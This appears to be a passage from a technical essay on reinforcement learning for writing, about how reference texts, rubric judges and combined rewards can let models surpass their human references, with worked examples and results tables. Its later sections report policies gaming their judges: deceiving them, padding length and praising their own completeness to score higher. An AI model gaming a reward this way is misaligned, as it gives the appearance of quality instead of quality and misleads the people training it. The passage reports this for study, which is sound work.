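The gains on exam questions show that practice at predicting text can improve performance on tasks not posed in the text. This bears on the ability claim, that the model acquires no ability the text's authors lacked, but that claim compares the model with the authors, and nobody gave the authors the tests. The people who wrote the competition solutions used by Dong and colleagues had presumably solved the problems, while the trained model got 56.3% on its test set. If so, the reference solutions were probably well above the model's level throughout.

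Comparing a model's score with the abilities of the people who wrote its training text could easily mislead when that text comes from the web. Someone who wrote a page on soil chemistry might do badly on a graduate physics question, so a model that scores 39% on GPQA-Diamond may well outscore many of the people it learned from. It may have outscored them at 31% too, before the training, because pretraining had already given it broader knowledge than any one author has. The score alone would not show whether the reward made the model better than its reference texts.

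A fair test would need reference texts by people of known ability, as in the chess experiments that trained only on games by players below a set rating. A trainer could collect student essays that examiners had graded for reasoning, reward a policy for predicting hidden passages in them, and have the same examiners grade the policy's own essays without knowing who wrote them. Comparing this policy with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same essays would show whether the reasoning made the difference.

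Among these studies, only Gurung and Lapata compared a model's writing directly with its references. The real chapters won so consistently in the first trials that Gurung and Lapata left them out of the later comparisons.

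## Adding other rewards to go beyond the references

A reconstruction reward doesn't favor writing that is better than the author's, because its formula leaves out quality. But a trainer can add a second reward that measures quality, use two rewards one after the other, or keep the references and change how the scoring uses them.

### A weighted sum

In the road-pricing example, the author writes endings A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and never writes D, the exemption for low earners, although it is the best of the four. Suppose the trainer now combines exact match with the editor's quality marks of 10, 7, 3 and 12, divided by 12 so that the highest mark counts as 1. If w is the weight on exact match, a policy that always writes ending y earns on average

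w p(y) + (1 − w) q(y)/12,

where p(y) is the author's probability and q(y) the quality mark.

| Ending | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

D scores higher than B once w falls below 5/11 (about 0.45). A scores higher than B only once w falls below 0.38, and by then D already scores higher than both. As w falls, the highest-scoring ending therefore changes directly from B, the author's usual ending, to D, which the author would never write. So the reward claim is false for this combined reward.

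The calculation assumes that the quality marks are right. Suppose a judge also gives 12 to a fifth ending, F, which reads smoothly but rests on an invented statistic and deserves a 2. The author never writes F either, so exact match gives it 0, the same as D. Any weight that gives D the highest total reward therefore gives F the same total. Exact match does protect somewhat against smaller errors. At a weight of 0.4, an ending that the author never writes needs a mark above 11 to beat B, so a mediocre ending that the judge overrates at 10 would lose. But so would an ending that really deserved a 10.

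If log-likelihood replaces exact match, the best policy changes gradually. It keeps some probability on everything the author writes, and it gives D none until the weight on log-likelihood falls below 0.3. At a weight of 0.1, it writes D 74% of the time, B 13%, A 7% and C 6%, for an average quality of 10.7.

A reward for resembling human text can apply to form alone. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from researchers at Meta, describes a small test with story writing in which the trainer multiplied a judge's score by a measure of surface form. A short program computed this measure by comparing features such as sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation with those of the human reference. Training on the judge's score alone had raised the policy's average sentence length from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human stories. With the extra factor, the average was 19.7 words and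 the judge's score stayed the same. Unlike multiplying by exact match, which would have given D zero reward whatever its quality, multiplying by surface form needn't lower D's reward, since an unusual proposal can have sentences of ordinary length.

### Reconstruction first, another reward later

If the trainer uses the rewards in sequence, they no longer compete within a single score. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, tested this on mathematics. In the first stage, they hid formulas and theorem names in worked solutions and rewarded the policy for restoring them, or shuffled the steps and rewarded it for the share of steps it put back in the right place. In the second stage, the policy solved problems from scratch and earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a solution unlike any in the training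 data could earn the full reward.

The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct, with the answer reward alone and with reconstruction first.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, answers only | Qwen2.5-3B, both stages | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, answers only | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
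| AMC 2023 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MATH500 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 78.5 |

The average gain is about 1.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 9.86% is a relative gain, which looks large because some of the scores were very low. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-3B's chance of solving a problem within eight attempts fell from 17.3% to 15.4%. The comparison models also appear to have skipped the first stage without any other training in its place, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. DeepSeek's models wrote many of the solutions, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about human references.

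Another result suggests that the first stage, reconstruction, may widen the range of solutions from which the answer reward can then select. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 problems, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 11.1% with or without reconstruction, but success within eight attempts was 31.8% with it and 28.7% without.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of selection in a task simple enough to analyse. The model has to multiply a string of 50 values, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples work through the product one value at a time, and the rest give only the answer. Small networks quickly learn the step-by-step method, but it is extremely hard for them to learn to give the answer directly.

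After ordinary next-token training, the model used each format about as often as it appeared in the data. It answered correctly whenever it worked through the product, and it guessed the rest of the time. Its most likely response was a short guess, so its accuracy at very low temperature stayed near 50% even after about ten million examples. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to rewarding correct answers, accuracy soon rose to 100%.

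The reason is that a worked answer always earns the reward and a guess earns it half the time. If the trainer trains only on the correct responses, the odds of a worked answer double with each round. They start at 1 to 3 and become 2 to 3, then 4 to 3, so after two rounds most responses are worked. An exact-match reward would instead have taught the policy to guess, because a guess matches the reference 37.5% of the time here (half of 75%) and a worked answer only 25%.

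The choice of first stage matters because a later reward can strengthen only what the policy sometimes writes. If D has a probability of 1%, a group of eight attempts includes it about 8% of the time, and the second reward can reinforce it each time it appears. If an exact-match stage has already driven D's probability almost to zero, the second reward may never have an example of it to reinforce. Log-likelihood is safer in this respect because it preserves less common answers. Even so, the winning method in this experiment was already in the training data.

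OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) is an early case of a second reward taking models past their references. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then had people choose between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and trained the policy on its scores. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, with fine-tuning alone, won 43%. (In translation, Xu and colleagues' preference training also took a model past its references, according to automatic metrics.)

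Reddit users' quick summaries are easier to beat than professional editors' work, so we can learn little from this result about exceptional writing. Stiennon and colleagues also found that, past a certain point in the second stage, further training kept raising the reward model's scores while people liked the summaries less.

Models have gone beyond the human record in areas where software can check the result. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the 1970s. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026) discusses another AI-written proof, which disproves a well-known conjecture in optimisation. No model could have copied these proofs from a reference, because nobody had written them before. They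 refute the ability claim for models that started from human text and then had further training, but they don't show how much a reconstruction stage would help.

### The reference as a list of facts to check

The captioning method VCap uses the reference caption to guide what the judge checks in the picture. The judge receives the picture, the reference caption and the policy's caption. It lists facts that the reference mentions and the policy's caption omits, along with claims on which the two captions disagree. It then counts an omission or an error only if the picture confirms it.

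Lu and colleagues explain why the maximum of such a reward isn't at the reference. They treat a picture as N separate facts, of which the reference mentions m and the policy correctly states c. If the reference's facts are a random sample of all the facts, the probability that the policy has covered every one of them is

P = (c/N) × ((c − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)).

If a picture has 20 facts and its reference mentions three, a policy that states ten facts has an 11% chance of covering all three, and one that states 15 has a 40% chance. Only a policy that states all 20 is certain to cover them. If the reference mentions only one fact, the chances are 50%, 75% and 100%. A reference with fewer facts makes the reward less steep, but a complete caption still earns the highest expected reward, because the policy can't predict which facts the reference will mention.

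The correctness score works similarly, because an error can be detected only if the reference mentions the same part of the picture. With a three-fact reference, two errors both go undetected 72% of the time, compared with 24% for a ten-fact reference.

This depends on the reference being a random sample, and real captions aren't random. They mention the tree in the foreground and leave out the ventilation units on the wall behind it. If only 12 of the 20 facts ever appear in references, a policy that states those 12 gets a perfect completeness score under the formula. There is then a ceiling again, set by the kinds of things captioners notice. Lu and colleagues object to a rival reward, based on questions about the picture, because the questions favour obvious facts. The same objection applies to their own references, which came from the untrained model.

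The actual judge gives scores from 0 to 10 instead of calculating these probabilities, and its instructions let it look for omissions that the reference doesn't mention. So the limit may be looser in practice than in the formula. The table shows average scores on two captioning benchmarks.

| Model or training | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, with eight billion parameters | 77.9 | 69.2 |
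| GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| VCap, first round | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| VCap, second round | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| First round, judge without the picture | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| First round, judge without the reference | 77.7 | 69.5 |

In the second round, Lu and colleagues trained the starting model again, using references written by the first-round model. The scores rose again, as one would expect if better references speed up learning without determining how good the model eventually becomes.

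The most surprising result is that giving the judge access to the picture added only half a point on CapMAS, even though the picture is supposed to free the policy from the reference's mistakes. A judge that only compared the policy's caption with the reference as text still raised the policy well above the model that wrote the references. Giving the judge the picture but no reference produced almost no improvement. The most important factor seems to have been that the reward penalised omissions and contradictions without penalising additional facts.

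This gives some hope for essays, which have no picture. A judge could use a reference essay as a list of points that a good answer might need, without marking the policy down for making other points. But completeness, which improves a caption, often weakens an argument. For example, an ending could propose buses, an exemption and a lower charge, and then add that poor commuters don't drive. It would cover more points than ending B but answer the objection less well.

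VCap's second-round captions averaged 1,511 words, four times as long as GPT-5.4's. The extra length improved accuracy in a limited sense. On 500 pictures, human annotators confirmed 4,137 omissions and 494 errors in VCap's captions, compared with 7,997 and 996 in GPT-5.4's. But the annotators' instructions excluded mood, aesthetic comment and interpretation, which account for much of the quality of a story or an essay. One VCap caption describes a street scene with a parked pickup truck as "quietly poetic", and the annotators could neither reward nor penalize that phrase.

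### A rubric learned from expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* uses references in another way, training the judge's criteria on expert text. The researchers removed one section from a published paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked other models which version was better. The model's version won between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had prepared, the model's version won every time.

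Their method, RL-XAR, tries to correct the rubric before any training begins.

1. The trainer collects passages by expert writers, and a model writes its own version of each from the same context.
2. A general prompt tells a language model how to write a rubric for each passage from the context alone. A judge then scores both versions with that rubric.
3. An optimising model reads the scores and the cases where the expert lost, and rewrites the general prompt to increase the expert's lead.
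4. GRPO trains the policy on the scores from the improved rubrics.
5. The trainer repeats the process with the new policy until the optimising model can no longer find a rubric on which the experts lead.

In a trial on research papers, a few rounds of rewriting the rubrics raised the experts' average score on held-out papers from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7. The early rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so a section scored higher if it crammed in the whole paper. The later ones gave credit for including only what belonged in that section.

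The judge doesn't need the reference when it grades the policy's text, so the policy gains nothing by guessing the expert's words. If experts on many subjects answer objections with evidence from their own figures, a rubric might come to reward that habit, and ending D would then score well even though the road-pricing author never writes it.

The table gives the results on a scale where the human text scores 10. For papers, it shows each writer's lowest score on three successive rubrics.

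| Writer | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |

The stories came from public-domain books, and the researchers used prize-winning authors to develop the rubrics. The large gain on stories was measured with the same rubrics that trained the policy, though a different judge applied them. In blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on paper sections and 19 to 1 on stories. They didn't compare the trained model's writing with the experts'.

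### Whether closing the gap restores the ceiling

RL-XAR stops when the experts no longer have a lead, but its reward isn't capped at expert level. A policy can earn a higher reward than the experts by selecting its material more carefully. The trained model scored 11.3 and 10.4 on the two paper rubrics used in its training. These scores don't prove that its writing is better, since the untrained model also got 10.4 on the second rubric and GPT-5.6 got 11.5.

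The difficulty comes when the trainer revises the rubric, because the optimising model's task is to make the expert win. If the policy has started to write endings like D that are better than the experts', the task is then to find a criterion that counts against them, perhaps that an ending should develop the essay's main proposal instead of introducing another. The instructions do call for reasons based on genuine quality and not superficial differences, which may prevent the worst cases. But the method assumes that the expert's text is better, and this will be wrong more often as the policy approaches expert level.

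So a ceiling does return, though it is softer than the one exact match imposes. It is also set by many experts together, so a policy could satisfy all their criteria in a single text, while each expert satisfies only some. The loop could produce a writer better than most of the experts it learned from before it ran out of criteria.

The choice of references still matters under this method. On the learned rubrics, well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, medium-quality papers 0.95 higher and weak papers 0.37 higher. A trainer who used ordinary writers' work as references would run out of useful differences between the references and the model's writing much sooner.

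The loop can also stop too early. As the judge, Qwen3.5-27B ranked a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones, even with the improved rubrics that led stronger judges to prefer the human text. A trainer relying on that judge would find no gap and conclude that the policy had reached expert level.

### The reference as an opponent

*R2-Write* gives full reward for beating the reference and half for a tie. If the judge ranks the road-pricing endings correctly and each ending serves as the reference as often as the author would write it, D beats every reference and earns 1. A beats B and C and ties with itself, for an average of 0.95. B earns 0.65 and C earns 0.20. The rewards now rank the endings by quality, and the author's probabilities affect only the gaps between the rewards.

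Those distances are small at the top of the scale. An ending better than the author's best earns only 0.05 more, and a masterpiece earns no more than D. The reward therefore favors endings that improve on the reference, but gives the model little incentive to write one that is much better.

The training also includes a reward for revising drafts. A judge finds each place in the reasoning trace where the policy criticises its own draft. For each criticism, the policy earns +1 if it found a real problem, proposed a suitable correction and made that correction in the final text, and −1 if any of these is missing. The trainer averages these scores and adds the average only when the final text at least ties with the reference.

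On WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, Qwen3-8B began at 71.8. Fine-tuning on 3,000 model-written examples of drafting and revision raised its score to 80.7. The reward for beating references brought it to 82.2, and the revision reward brought it to 83.8. About three quarters of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which was a form of imitation.

### The reference as a member of the group

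Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, put the human text in the same group as the policy's attempts. For each prompt, the policy writes five stories, a published story joins them as the sixth, and a judge scores all six with the same rubric. GRPO then treats the human story almost as if the policy had written it. The strength of its effect is

α (r* − μ)/σ,

where r* is the human story's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's five scores, and α is a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps.

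Suppose the policy's stories average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the human story scores 0.7. The value is +0.8, so training makes the human story more probable, much as fine-tuning would. If the policy later averages 0.8, the value becomes −0.4 and training makes the human story less probable. This reward therefore pushes the policy away from a reference once the judge scores the policy's own stories higher on average, whereas a reconstruction reward would keep pulling it back.

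After training on 1,388 stories from published anthologies, the nine-billion-parameter model had an Elo rating of 1419 on prompts from similar anthologies, up from 1086. (Elo is calculated from wins and losses, as in chess.) The published stories were rated 1464 and GPT-5.4's were rated 1574. Those ratings imply that the judge would prefer the published story to the trained model's about 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4's story to the published one about 65% of the time.

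Gemini 3 Flash was the judge both in training and in these comparisons, so the ratings measure how well the policy satisfies the judge it was trained on. In a separate blind test, human readers preferred the trained model to the original and rated it about as good as a model three times its size. That test doesn't show whether the trained model came close to the published writers.

If the judge in this design undervalues expert prose, it gives the policy's stories too much credit and makes the human story's value turn negative too soon. The policy would then learn to avoid good writing that it had not yet matched.

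### The judge as the new limit

Each of these methods for writing makes a judge's opinion the final standard instead of the author's text. Silver and Sutton's objection to human raters also applies here, because the model judging the essays doesn't observe their effects either.

The new limit can still be higher than the old one, because recognising good writing may be easier than producing it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote paper sections and then judged them against the experts' sections. It preferred its own sections when it used the initial rubrics, but with the learned rubrics it preferred the experts' by an average of 1.35 points on held-out papers. Given suitable criteria, the model could apparently recognise qualities that its own writing lacked.

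A judge whose scores track quality on average may still misrank the best texts. The better of two clumsy drafts tends to be clearer and more fluent, so rewarding fluency improves the policy at first. But the best expert texts may be abrupt, or leave out things the judge rewards. Once the policy writes at that level, further training raises the score and lowers the quality. The judge may have reached its limit early in the Wikipedia experiment, since the Meta researchers attribute the small gain partly to the model that graded the policy during training.

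Policies also exploit flaws in a judge that no human writer would have exposed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models could earn high scores by deceiving the judge, and that the deception also worked on a different judge. Milder cases are common. Models that wrote paper sections without a length limit produced two or three times as much text as the human authors and scored higher because of it. Rajendhran and colleagues found that models trained to satisfy the positive items in their rubric wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. Lu and colleagues told their judge to mark down captions that include praise of their own completeness.

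Such repairs depend on somebody noticing the fault. A second judge helps when the two make different mistakes. References also help, because a judge that ranks published experts' writing below ordinary model prose is making a mistake. But this test works only up to the experts' level. When a judge prefers the policy's essay to the best human essay available, the trainer can't tell from the references whether the policy has surpassed the expert or exploited a flaw in the judge.

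In mathematics, a proof checker resolves this doubt. Nothing comparable can check a whole essay, but parts of it can be checked. *R2-Write* separates errors that a judge can identify, such as wrong facts, faulty citations and repetition, from matters of taste. For ending D, software could recalculate the cost of exempting low earners from the essay's traffic figures, and a search could confirm that the sources exist. A reward for passing those checks would penalize F for its invented statistic without penalizing D, which exact match could not do. The checks cannot determine whether an exemption answers the objection better than new buses would.
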